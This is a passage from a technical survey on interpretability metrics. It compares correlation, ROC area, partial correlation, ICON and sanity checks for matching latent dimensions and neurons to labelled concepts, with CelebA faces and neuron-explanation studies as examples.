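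Spearman correlation is less useful for yes-or-no labels because its ceiling falls even faster than Pearson's as attributes become rarer. The area under the ROC curve is a better choice. It is the probability that a random face with the attribute has a higher value than a random face without it. However common the attribute is, the area is 0.5 for an unrelated dimension and 1 for a dimension where a threshold perfectly separates faces with the attribute from those without it. If half the faces wear lipstick, it would be about 0.67 for dimension 63.

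Like Pearson correlation, both measures miss U-shaped relations, such as the earlier one between head angle and being in profile, so mutual information is still needed for those. For dimension 63, mutual information would add little if the dimension follows a bell curve in each group, since its value would be about 0.07 bits out of a possible 1.

Circular factors such as the direction of light cause a different problem. Suppose a model encodes the direction in two dimensions, as the sine and cosine of the angle, and light comes equally often from all sides. If the label is an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, its Pearson correlation is -0.78 with the sine dimension and 0 with the cosine dimension. Measuring the angle from a starting point a quarter-turn away swaps the two results, apart from the sign. A researcher could therefore conclude that only one dimension encodes the light, and the choice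 of starting point would determine which one. Mutual information avoids this problem because it is the same for both dimensions. Another solution is to correlate the dimensions with the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle itself.

### Known and continuous factors

Correlations can be much higher when the data vary in only a few continuous factors. In *PCAAE*, Pham, Ladjal and Newson (2020) trained an autoencoder one latent dimension at a time. Each step freezes the earlier dimensions, adds a new one that is penalized for correlating with them, and trains a new decoder. On images of single ellipses, the first dimension had an absolute correlation of 0.97 with the ellipse's area, and the other two had correlations of 0.03 or less. The highest correlation with area was 0.83 for a plain VAE and 0.90 for a beta-VAE.

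Pham and colleagues generated the ellipses from two axis lengths and a rotation angle, but they scored the remaining dimensions against the ratio of vertical to horizontal diameter and the ratio of the two diagonal diameters. The highest correlations were 0.72 and 0.61. Together, these ratios describe orientation much as a sine and cosine do. Orientation is circular, because a half-turn leaves an ellipse unchanged, so correlations with the rotation angle could have been low even if the model encoded orientation perfectly. The choice of factors therefore mattered as much as the choice of statistic.

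They also applied the method to a generator of realistic faces, making small random changes around one starting face. Classifiers estimated the hair colour, head pose and gender of the generated faces. For each attribute, the table shows the highest absolute correlation with any of five latent dimensions, with the second highest in brackets. Beta-TCVAE and FactorVAE are VAE variants whose training also favours independent dimensions.

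| Model | Hair colour | Head pose | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.36 (0.34) | 0.53 (0.36) | 0.58 (0.49) |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.53 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.26) | 0.53 (0.33) |
| FactorVAE | 0.70 (0.09) | 0.66 (0.46) | 0.53 (0.37) |
| PCAAE | 0.70 (0.16) | 0.80 (0.24) | 0.56 (0.14) |

The plain autoencoder has the dimension most correlated with gender, but another of its dimensions is almost as strongly correlated. PCAAE's advantage is the large gap between its most correlated dimension and the next, which the highest correlation alone does not show. These correlations are hard to compare with the 0.303 for dimension 63, because variation around one face leaves out most of the differences between people.

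The table and a figure caption in the paper link PCAAE's third dimension to gender, while the text links it to hair thickness. Both labels could be reasonable, since even a correlation of 0.56 with gender means that gender shares only 31 percent of the dimension's variance.

Vafaii (2023), in *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function with Generative Modeling*, tested a hierarchical VAE, which arranges its latent dimensions in several levels. The inputs were synthetic patterns of visual motion with known factors, such as the observer's own movement and the movement of an object. Individual dimensions had stronger linear correlations with these factors in the hierarchical model than in a non-hierarchical VAE. But the non-hierarchical model also left objects out of the scenes it generated, so a weak correlation with object motion could mean that it never learned the factor, rather than that it spread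 the factor over many dimensions.

### Comparison with face cells

The same kind of score can compare latent dimensions with brain neurons instead of with human labels. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) used recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain, taken while the animals viewed 2,100 faces. They trained beta-VAEs on the same faces and tested whether single latent dimensions could explain the responses of single neurons.

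For each neuron, they fitted a regression that predicts its response from all the latent dimensions and uses as few of them as possible. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, the preprint of the study, gives the formula for the resulting alignment score:

$$C = \sum_j \rho_j \left(1 - H(p_j)\right)$$

Here $p_j$ gives the share of neuron $j$'s regression weight on each latent dimension, $H$ is the entropy of these shares divided by its maximum, and $\rho_j$ is the neuron's share of the total weight over all neurons. The bracketed term is the same entropy-based selectivity as for classifier filters, with latent dimensions in place of classes.

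The beta-VAEs scored higher on alignment than every other model tested, including plain VAEs, face classifiers and a handcrafted model of face shape and appearance. They scored about as high as small groups of the recorded neurons did when compared with the whole population. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with random mixtures of their responses, the scores fell sharply. The match therefore depends on individual neurons, not only on the model and the brain area containing similar information overall.

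Higgins and colleagues confirmed the result with a simpler measure based on Pearson correlation. For each neuron, they divided the highest absolute correlation with any latent dimension by the sum of its absolute correlations with all of them. This ratio was also highest for the beta-VAE, but it depends on how many dimensions a model uses. Over 2,100 images, a neuron's absolute correlation with an unrelated dimension averages about 0.017. If a neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with one dimension, the ratio is 0.76 with nine unrelated dimensions and 0.42 with 40. The beta-VAEs started with 50 dimensions but used between 10 and 50 of them, depending on beta, so the ratio may favour them. For the alignment score, Higgins and colleagues ruled out sparseness as the sole explanation by comparing the beta-VAEs with equally sparse random models, which scored lower.

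To name the 11 dimensions of one beta-VAE, 300 people viewed how faces changed as each dimension varied and chose among 17 options, including "none of the above". The names therefore describe how each dimension affects the output. On average, 32.1 percent of raters agreed on a label, compared with 11.8 percent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 70.5 percent for the clearest dimension to 10.9 percent for the least clear, which is no better than chance. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing*, likewise found that human raters could interpret most but not all of their model's dimensions.

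The names may still be imprecise. One dimension appears to control smiling, and neuron 136 responds to it, but the preprint describes the faces as having neutral expressions. Either some faces were not quite neutral, or the dimension encodes smaller differences in mouth shape that look like a smile when exaggerated.

### Which pixels a latent dimension depends on

We might also identify a dimension by the parts of the image that affect it. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) computed saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a latent dimension's value. They measured the Pearson correlation between the maps of different dimensions in the same model. If dimensions specialise in separate parts of the image as beta increases, these correlations should fall.

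Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 VAEs on handwritten digits and 120 on dSprites, a set of simple shapes with known size and position, using beta values of 1, 5 and 10. As beta rose, the correlation between saliency maps fell slightly for the digits (a Spearman correlation of -0.15 with beta) but increased for the shapes (0.43). They explain that different factors can depend on the same pixels. The edges of a shape, for example, reveal both its size and its position, so two dimensions could separate these factors perfectly and still have similar saliency maps.

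The maps were also inconsistent between images. In one model, the same dimension depended on the interior of one square but only on the edges of another. A single map is therefore a weak basis for naming a dimension, even in a model trained to separate factors.

Entropy can also measure specialisation, using each latent dimension's share of a pixel's total saliency. Lower entropy means that fewer dimensions depend on the pixel. But a higher beta can also lower entropy by leaving some dimensions unused, so a fair comparison would include only the active dimensions and divide by the maximum entropy for that number of dimensions.

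## Facial attributes that occur together

The labels in CelebA overlap heavily, so a dimension named after lipstick might instead represent one of many other attributes. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, computed Pearson correlations between the labels across all 202,599 photographs.

| Labels | Correlation |
|---|---|
| heavy makeup and lipstick | 0.80 |
| male and lipstick | -0.79 |
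| smiling and high cheekbones | 0.68 |
| male and heavy makeup | -0.67 |
| male and necktie | 0.33 |
| necktie and the facial-hair labels | 0.06 to 0.10 |

The "male" label records how someone classified the face from its appearance, not how the person identifies.

### Borrowed correlation

Suppose a latent dimension $L$ responds only to attribute $A$, and $A$ correlates with attribute $B$. If the relations are linear, then

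$$r(L,B) = r(L,A) \times r(A,B)$$

If the two correlations are 0.5 and 0.8, $L$ has a correlation of 0.4 with $B$ even though it does not encode $B$. When $A$ is a yes-or-no label, a straight line always passes through both group means, so the rule holds as long as $B$ makes no difference to $L$ among faces with the same label for $A$.

In CelebA, a dimension that tracks only heavy makeup and has a correlation of 0.5 with it would also have a correlation of 0.40 with lipstick and -0.33 with male. All three would probably be among the five attributes that Chouman and colleagues store for that dimension.

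If a dimension tracks exactly one listed attribute, the correlations it borrows from that attribute are always weaker than its correlation with the attribute itself, so the tracked attribute should rank first. Lipstick's first place on dimension 63 is therefore some evidence for that label, even though the correlation is only 0.303. The ranking is less reliable when correlations are weak. If a dimension has a true correlation of 0.10 with makeup and a borrowed one of 0.08 with lipstick, lipstick will rank above makeup in about one in six samples of 1,000 faces. If the dimension tracks something nobody labelled, all its correlations are borrowed, and the top attribute is only the closest substitute.

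### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures what remains of the relation between $L$ and $B$ after removing the part that $A$ predicts. One way to compute it is to predict both $L$ and $B$ from $A$ by linear regression and correlate the two sets of errors. The formula gives the same result:

$$r(L,B \mid A) = \frac{r(L,B) - r(L,A)\,r(A,B)}{\sqrt{\big(1-r(L,A)^2\big)\big(1-r(A,B)^2\big)}}$$

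The numerator is the observed correlation minus the borrowed one. In the example, an observed correlation of 0.40 gives a partial correlation of 0 between $L$ and $B$, controlling for $A$. If the observed correlation is 0.45, the numerator is 0.05, and dividing by 0.52 gives about 0.10. At 0.40, the partial correlation between $L$ and $A$, controlling for $B$, is still 0.33, which shows that $A$ is the attribute that matters.

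The CelebA labels show how much a partial correlation can differ from a raw one. The correlation between male and heavy makeup is -0.67, but only -0.09 after controlling for lipstick. The calculation is the same whichever variable is the cause, so this difference does not show that lipstick causes the relation. More plausibly, sex influences both kinds of makeup.

Controlling for one attribute may not be enough. Suppose a dimension rises equally with heavy makeup and with the absence of the male label, and has a correlation of 0.46 with each. It would then have a correlation of 0.44 with lipstick, even though it doesn't respond to lipstick itself. Controlling for makeup alone reduces the correlation with lipstick to 0.13, and it falls to zero only after controlling for both makeup and the male label.

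### Where the correction fails

Partial correlation becomes unreliable when two labels are nearly identical. If each label applies to half the faces, a correlation of 0.8 between them means that about 100 faces in 1,000 have one label without the other. At 0.98, only ten do, so a few annotation errors can change the result. Partial correlation can also be low for the attribute that $L$ encodes. If $L$ encodes $A$ and has a correlation of 0.5 with it, and $A$ has a correlation of 0.98 with $B$, the partial correlation between $L$ and $A$, controlling for $B$, is only 0.11.

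If the label for $A$ contains errors, controlling for it removes only part of the correlation between $L$ and $B$ that is due to $A$. Suppose 5 percent of the labels for $A$ are wrong at random, and $A$ applies to half the faces. The recorded label then has a correlation of 0.45 with $L$ and 0.72 with $B$, and the partial correlation between $L$ and $B$ is 0.12 instead of 0. In a large sample, that would look like a small but real contribution from $B$.

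Controlling for an attribute can fail when the relation is nonlinear. Suppose $L$ encodes how far a head is turned, regardless of direction, and $A$ is the signed angle. Left and right turns cancel, as in the earlier head-angle example, so controlling for $A$ doesn't change the correlation between $L$ and whether the face is in profile, even though $A$ determines both.

No calculation can control for a concept that has no label. None of CelebA's 40 labels records, for instance, whether a photograph was taken at a film premiere or a football match.

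### Balancing the data

A researcher can also remove the correlation from the data, rather than correct the score, by drawing equal numbers of faces with both attributes, only $A$, only $B$, and neither. $A$ and $B$ are then uncorrelated, so a dimension that responds only to $A$ has an expected correlation of zero with $B$. Unlike partial correlation, this also works when the effect of one attribute on the dimension depends on the other.

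Balancing the attributes reduces the number of usable photographs. If two attributes have a correlation of 0.8 and each applies to half of 1,000 faces, the two smallest of the four groups have 50 faces each, so a balanced set has only 200. With this smaller set, the typical chance correlation rises from 0.03 to 0.07. Balancing all 40 attributes at once would require more than a trillion groups.

Some combinations of gender and facial attributes are very rare. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) lists the share of women among faces with each attribute, in a dataset with almost the same labels as CelebA. The share is 99 percent for lipstick, and rounds to 100 percent for heavy makeup and zero for goatees. Park and He grouped photographs by attributes that occur together, and found that only 255 of the 21,030 photographs in a group defined by ageing and facial hair had the female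 label. The few exceptions may also be mislabelled or unusual in other ways, so balancing the groups can give a lot of weight to odd photographs.

Generating faces avoids the shortage only if someone controls the attributes. In *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), classifiers labelled 170,000 generated faces, and the labels for lipstick and heavy makeup agreed on 93.7 percent of them. The labels for lipstick and male were opposite on 93.3 percent. The classifiers may have added to the correlation. In *Attention IoU* (2025), the predicted labels for lipstick and male had an absolute correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for CelebA's own labels.

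Another option is to leave correlated attributes out of the evaluation. *NashAE* (2022) introduces a score that sums, over all included attributes, the gap between how well the best and second-best latent dimensions detect each one. The score excludes any attribute whose entropy falls by more than 20 percent once another attribute is known, including male, lipstick and earrings. *From Core to Detail* (2026) uses the same rule. The remaining attributes are easier to score fairly, but the rule removes the cases where a dimension is most likely to be given the wrong name.

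### Separating concept vectors

The same problem affects concepts represented by many neurons. A concept vector (or concept activation vector) is a direction in a layer's activations that points from inputs without a concept towards inputs with it. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) computed similar vectors for 13 CelebA attributes in a face model and found, for example, that the vectors for bald and gray hair were positively correlated, which it interpreted as agreeing with human intuition. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues treat such correlations as a problem to remove.

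Erogullari and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, to recognise blond hair in CelebA. For each of the dataset's 40 attributes, they regressed the last convolutional layer's activations on the attribute's label. This gave a vector whose entries show how much each neuron's activity changes with the label. The vectors for attributes such as beard and necktie pointed in similar directions, which the researchers attribute to how often these features appear together in photographs of men.

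Yet the necktie label has correlations of only 0.06 to 0.10 with the facial-hair labels. The product rule may explain how the vectors can still align. If a layer encodes only $A$, the rule applies to every neuron, so the vector for $B$ is a scaled copy of the vector for $A$. Their cosine similarity is 1 even if the correlation between the labels is only 0.1. Beards and neckties are both more common in photographs of men, so both vectors may largely reflect the difference between male and female faces.

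To separate the vectors, Erogullari and colleagues trained them together with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \,\lVert CC^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2$$

The first term keeps each vector aligned with its own concept. The rows of $C$ are the vectors, so $CC^{\top}$ holds their pairwise cosine similarities, and the second term penalises any pair that is not orthogonal. After 300 epochs on CelebA with $\alpha = 0.01$, the vectors were orthogonal or nearly orthogonal in both networks, and the networks themselves had not changed.

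Separating the vectors slightly reduced how well they detected their concepts, measured by the average area under the ROC curve. Detection improved most for pale skin and worsened most for young. In a second experiment, which started from random vectors, $\alpha$ values between 0.0001 and 1 produced right angles between the vectors and slightly better detection than no penalty, but much larger values made detection far worse.

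Erogullari and colleagues then used the vectors to edit photographs with a generative face model. Adding the original necktie vector gave people moustaches and glasses as well as neckties. The separated vector added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face. The evidence for this is visual examples rather than a measured success rate.

In a second test, Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40 percent of photographs of blond people and 0.5 percent of the others, so that a classifier would learn to use it as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the original timestamp vector from the activations made the classifier slightly less dependent on the timestamp but sharply reduced its accuracy on clean photographs. Removing the separated vector instead gave good accuracy on both clean and timestamped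 photographs.

The edits are better evidence than the right angles, because two vectors can be at a right angle even when their readings are correlated. If two neurons always rise and fall together, a vector that reads only the first is at a right angle to one that reads only the second, yet their readings have a correlation of 1. Using the penalty also means assuming that every pair of concepts should be at a right angle. For lipstick and makeup, that may move the vectors away from what the network has learned.

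### Dividing the variance with ICON

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) criticises scores that test one concept at a time, and describes enforcing orthogonality as treating only a symptom. Its method, ICON, considers all the concepts and the outcome that the network predicts together, and estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations to attribute to each.

ICON first uses partial least squares to find one weighted combination of concepts and one of activations that vary together as much as possible. It subtracts this pair and looks for the next, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1 percent. ICON then divides the variance each pair explains among the concepts. It starts with the concept that has the largest weight and assigns each concept only the variance that earlier concepts haven't explained. The shares of all concepts, the outcome, and the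 unexplained part add up to 1.

The running example shows how much the order matters. With correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 between $L$ and the two attributes, and 0.8 between the attributes, $A$ and $B$ together explain 25 percent of the variance in $L$. Common methods divide it differently:

| Method | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|
| each attribute alone | 25% | 16% |
| only what the other attribute cannot explain | 9% | 0% |
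| average over both orders (Shapley value) | 17% | 8% |
| strongest attribute first (ICON) | 25% | 0% |

ICON gives the correct answer here because $L$ responds only to $A$. But if $A$ applied to half the faces and more than 10 percent of its labels were wrong, its measured correlation with $L$ would fall below 0.40. ICON would then process $B$ first and assign the shared variance to it. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot determine which concept the shared variance belongs to, and they chose this rule to reduce false positives. ICON's lists of important concepts are therefore short partly because of the rule.

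They tested ICON on simulated images where they could calculate each concept's true importance, which was zero for 85 of the 100 concepts. With 500 images and 30 concepts at a time, ICON had an error of 0.34 in one hidden layer and 0.22 in the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best alternative in each layer had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the network's single output value, the method in the table's second row had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 against 0.15. When irrelevant concepts had a correlation of 0.6 with relevant ones, linear probes gave them 8 to 12 times as much importance as when they were uncorrelated. ICON gave them at most 20 percent more.

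Rane and colleagues added a microscope-lens mark to skin-cancer photographs and tested a classifier that had been trained on images without the mark. They raised the correlation between the mark and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. At every correlation, ICON attributed less than 1 percent of the importance in the last two layers to the mark, while linear probes attributed up to 12 percent. For classifiers trained to rely on the mark, ICON attributed up to 43 percent.

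ICON also found a likely shortcut in a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0 percent accuracy. It attributed the final layer mainly to sex, while linear probes also linked the layer to body mass index and other health-related concepts. Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23. If half the people were men and half were binge drinkers, guessing from sex alone would be right 61.5 percent of the time, so sex could account for all of the network's accuracy. After the network was retrained on data where the two were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3 percent, though the smaller training set could explain some of the drop.

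A concept can get a misleadingly high score because it correlates with another concept. In a network that estimates age from brain scans, employment status had the highest linear-probe score after age, probably because older people are more likely to be retired. ICON gave employment status a score near zero, and a separate statistical test found no significant relation between employment status and the network's prediction after controlling for age and seven other concepts.

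Rane and colleagues did not test ICON on faces. Like partial correlation, ICON assumes linear relations and applies only to labelled concepts. The share it leaves unexplained, about 22 percent for the age prediction, can indicate that something is missing, but not whether it is an unlabelled concept or a nonlinear relation.

### When the combination is the concept

Lipstick is part of makeup, so the variance their labels share partly reflects overlap in meaning, and controlling for heavy makeup removes that overlap. The partial correlation then measures only how the dimension varies with lipstick beyond what heavy makeup predicts. It can be low even when the dimension responds to lipstick.

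A network may also have learned the combination itself. If two attributes nearly always occur together, a model that compresses faces can save space by describing both with one dimension. Suppose such a dimension has a correlation of 0.5 with each of two attributes, which have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Its partial correlation with each attribute, controlling for the other, is only 0.19. A reader might conclude that the dimension has little to do with either attribute, even though it tracks the pair.

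*PCA-VAE* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) gives possible examples from a face model trained without labels on 30,000 celebrity faces. The model replaces the random draws of a VAE with principal component analysis, which produces uncorrelated latent dimensions ordered by how much variance they explain. Raising the eighth dimension tended to make a face smile and look more feminine, while lowering it made the face sadder and more masculine. In the tenth, sunglasses and a confident pose often appeared with more masculine features.

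Lu and colleagues suggest that these combinations reflect which attributes occur together in the training photographs. This is plausible for glasses, since only 21 percent of the faces with eyeglasses in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* are women's. But Lu and colleagues judged the changes by eye on one face, so the pattern may not hold for other faces. The examples also show that uncorrelated dimensions can still mix attributes, which is a problem for any model trained on correlated factors.

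Faces with only one of the two attributes can help show whether a dimension tracks the combination, or tracks one attribute and correlates with the other only because they occur together. A dimension that tracks only makeup will have similar values for faces with makeup whether or not they have lipstick, while one that tracks the combination will be high only when both are present. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a sample of 1,000 has about 50 faces with each attribute alone, which is enough to detect the difference of one standard deviation that a correlation of 0.5 implies here. Almost no male faces have heavy makeup, so natural photographs may not be enough to determine which of those two attributes a dimension encodes.

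## Sanity checks on scores for neuron explanations

A useful score should at least be higher for the right concept than for one that is clearly too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that most of the scores in use do not meet this requirement.

They describe evaluating an explanation as comparing two lists with one entry per input. One list, $a$, holds the neuron's activations, and the other, $c$, records where the concept in the explanation is present. These lists are single columns from the two tables that Knauer and Rodner use. A score is any function $s(a, c)$. This description fits 19 published studies, which differ in the function, the source of the labels, the size of an input (a whole image, a pixel or a token) and the choice of inputs.

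In many crowdsourced studies, people look at the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether the explanation fits them. In this framework, that measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that have the concept. Precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. Some papers swap the two names because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that have the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

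### A neuron for pets

Suppose a neuron is active on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The right explanation is "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues give the first three scores for four candidate explanations, and the other two can be calculated from the same lists.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
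| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | undefined |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". The correlation for "animal" is undefined because every picture shows an animal, so the label has a standard deviation of zero. Adding six pictures of empty landscapes gives "animal" a correlation of 0.58 and raises the correlation for "dog" to 0.77. The other four scores stay the same because they ignore inputs that have neither the concept nor an activation, whereas Pearson correlation depends on how many such inputs there are.

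### Removing and adding labels

Two tests turn this example into a general check. The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels has about doubled, which makes the concept too broad. Both tests leave the activations unchanged. If the original concept was right, a sound score must fall in both.

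We can test which scores can fail with an ideal neuron, which has a value of 1 on every input with the concept and 0 on all others. A share $\gamma$ of inputs has the concept. Every score in the table below starts at 1 for this neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues derive the drops in the first five rows, and the last row follows from the definition of Pearson correlation.

| Score | Drop with half the labels | Drop with twice the labels |
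|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | $\gamma/2$ | $\gamma$ |
| Pearson correlation | $1-\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}}$ | $1-\sqrt{\frac{1-2\gamma}{2-2\gamma}}$ |

When a concept is rare, both tests barely change accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the label agree. If one input in 1,000 has the concept, accuracy drops by 0.0005 in one test and 0.001 in the other, because nearly all agreement comes from inputs with neither the concept nor an activation. Pearson correlation drops by about 0.29 in both tests, however rare the concept is.

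The difference between a neuron's mean activation with and without the concept also fails the missing-labels test for rare concepts. After labels are removed, the ideal neuron still has a mean of 1 on the inputs that keep their label, and its mean on the others rises only from 0 to 0.0005, so the difference barely changes. Pearson correlation multiplies this difference by a factor that depends on prevalence, and halving the number of labels lowers that factor by almost 30 percent. Pearson correlation therefore passes because it depends on prevalence, which also makes correlations with common and rare attributes hard to compare.

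The area under the ROC curve has no such factor, so it gives almost the same value to a rare concept and to a random half of that concept's examples.

### Which scores passed

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on eight sets of units:

- the final layer of a vision transformer and a late hidden layer of ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet
- the final layer and a late hidden layer of ResNet-18, trained on the scene photographs of Places365
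- 112 units trained to detect attributes of birds in the CUB-200 dataset, and 112 linear probes for the same attributes on the image encoder of CLIP
- the final-layer units of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL that predict the 500 most common tokens, tested on web text.

Each test checked whether a unit's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall by that much for more than 90 percent of units in each test, both on average over the real units and for ideal neurons at every concept frequency tried. The table gives the averages for real units.

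| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |
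| Area under the ROC curve, ranking by activation | 52.8% | 100% | fail |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fail |

When a score falls for about 50 percent of units, the changes are usually due to chance. Precision fell for about half the units because removing labels at random leaves it unchanged on average.

F1 and IoU did worse than their averages suggest on the final layer of the Places365 network, where they fell for only 57 percent of units in the missing-labels test. The cause may be the activation threshold, which both scores need to count a neuron as active. Suppose the threshold is so high that the neuron counts as active on only five images, all of which are among the 100 that contain the concept. F1 is then 0.095. With half the labels removed, it rises to about 0.11 if three of the five images keep their label and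 drops to 0.07 if two do. Pearson correlation needs no threshold, and it fell for at least 97 percent of units in every set and both tests.

F1 and IoU also had an advantage in the hidden layers. The right concept for a hidden neuron is unknown, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the label with the highest IoU, and altering that label is especially likely to lower IoU.

Cosine similarity passed, but adding a constant to every activation changes it. Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the means. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute units, cosine similarity lost almost all of its ability to match units to their concepts. The other scores did not change.

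### Rare concepts and selected inputs

Pearson correlation passes the sanity checks when researchers compute it over all inputs or a random sample, but some studies use a top-and-random sample, with half strongly activating inputs and half random ones. With 25 of each, the correlation fell for only 60 percent of units in the extra-labels test.

Rare concepts explain the change. The extra labels go to random inputs, so a top-and-random sample usually contains one only if it is among the 25 random inputs. The chance of that is about

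$$1 - (1-\gamma)^{25}$$

This probability is 93 percent for a concept present in a tenth of inputs, 22 percent for one present in a hundredth, and 2.5 percent for one present in a thousandth. In simulations with ideal neurons, the correlation fell in 92.8, 22.6 and 2.7 percent of cases, respectively. In nearly all the other cases, the sample contained no evidence that the concept was too broad.

A well-known evaluation used this kind of sample. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model and predict the activations from each explanation, then correlated the predictions with the real values. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI interpreted as accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

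In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring explanations. To measure precision, they had a language model write sentences containing words that fit each explanation. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. On average, precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56.

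Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The original score used five top examples and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the random examples include such a text only about 0.5 percent of the time, so the explanation can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

Overly broad explanations account for the low precision but not the low recall. Recall was low because the neurons also responded to text outside their explanations. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's claim was about the strongest activations, so some of the low recall could come from weak responses that the explanations were never meant to cover.

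Selecting inputs is safe if the calculation corrects for it. In a follow-up study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used importance sampling. They draw input $x_i$ with a probability $q(x_i)$, which is higher when the neuron's activation and an image-text model's guess about the concept are both far from average. They then weight each input by how much they over- or under-sampled it:

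$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{N\,q(x_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs drawn, $N$ is the number in the whole dataset, and $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde c_i$ are the standardised activation and label. An input drawn ten times as often as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much. The method needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy.

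Labelling errors also distort scores more when a concept is rare. The crowd workers in this study were wrong about 13 percent of the time. If 50 of 50,000 images show a certain class and one worker labels each image, the workers would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. A neuron that identified the class perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.07 with those labels. To reduce the problem, the study used two workers per image and combined their answers by Bayes' rule, with the image-text model's guess as the starting probability.

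The study then compared five methods of explaining neurons, using 100 neurons from a late layer in each of two ImageNet networks. The average correlation between explanation and activation was 0.19 for the best method and between 0.12 and 0.16 for the others. A correlation of 0.19 means the explanation accounts for less than 4 percent of the variance in activation. The low ceiling on correlation for rare concepts partly explains this, and remaining label errors may also contribute. The best method chose its explanations with the same image-text model used in the evaluation, which could have favoured it, but it also ranked first when the answers were combined without the model's guess.

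### Correlated concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable. For example, the tests don't show whether a different, correlated concept would have scored as well.

With Pearson correlation, neither test can distinguish the right concept from a correlated wrong one, because both choose labels at random. This multiplies the expected correlation between any neuron and any concept by a factor that depends only on how common the concept is. The two factors are the square roots in the last row of the earlier table. For example, the dimension that tracks heavy makeup has a correlation of 0.5 with that attribute and, because makeup and lipstick are correlated, 0.40 with lipstick. If each attribute applies to 20 percent of faces, removing half the labels lowers the two correlations to 0.33 and 0.27, and doubling the labels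 lowers them to 0.31 and 0.24. Both fall by the same proportion, so telling the concepts apart requires a direct comparison, such as a partial correlation.

Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random changes with real categories from WordNet, such as a broader category that contains the class. Pearson correlation still fell for at least 99.6 percent of units. This test covers pairs where one concept includes the other, like "animal" and "dog", but not concepts that merely occur together.

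Another of their experiments comes closer because wrong concepts compete with the right one. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept in ten settings where they knew the right concept, and measured how consistently the right pairings ranked above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one close to 0. Pearson correlation had the highest average, 0.88, compared with 0.81 for F1 and IoU, 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for Pearson correlation on top-and-random samples. Recall got 0.999 on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but only 0.08 after they added 400 broader categories and units for them. Pearson correlation fell only from 1.00 to 0.94.

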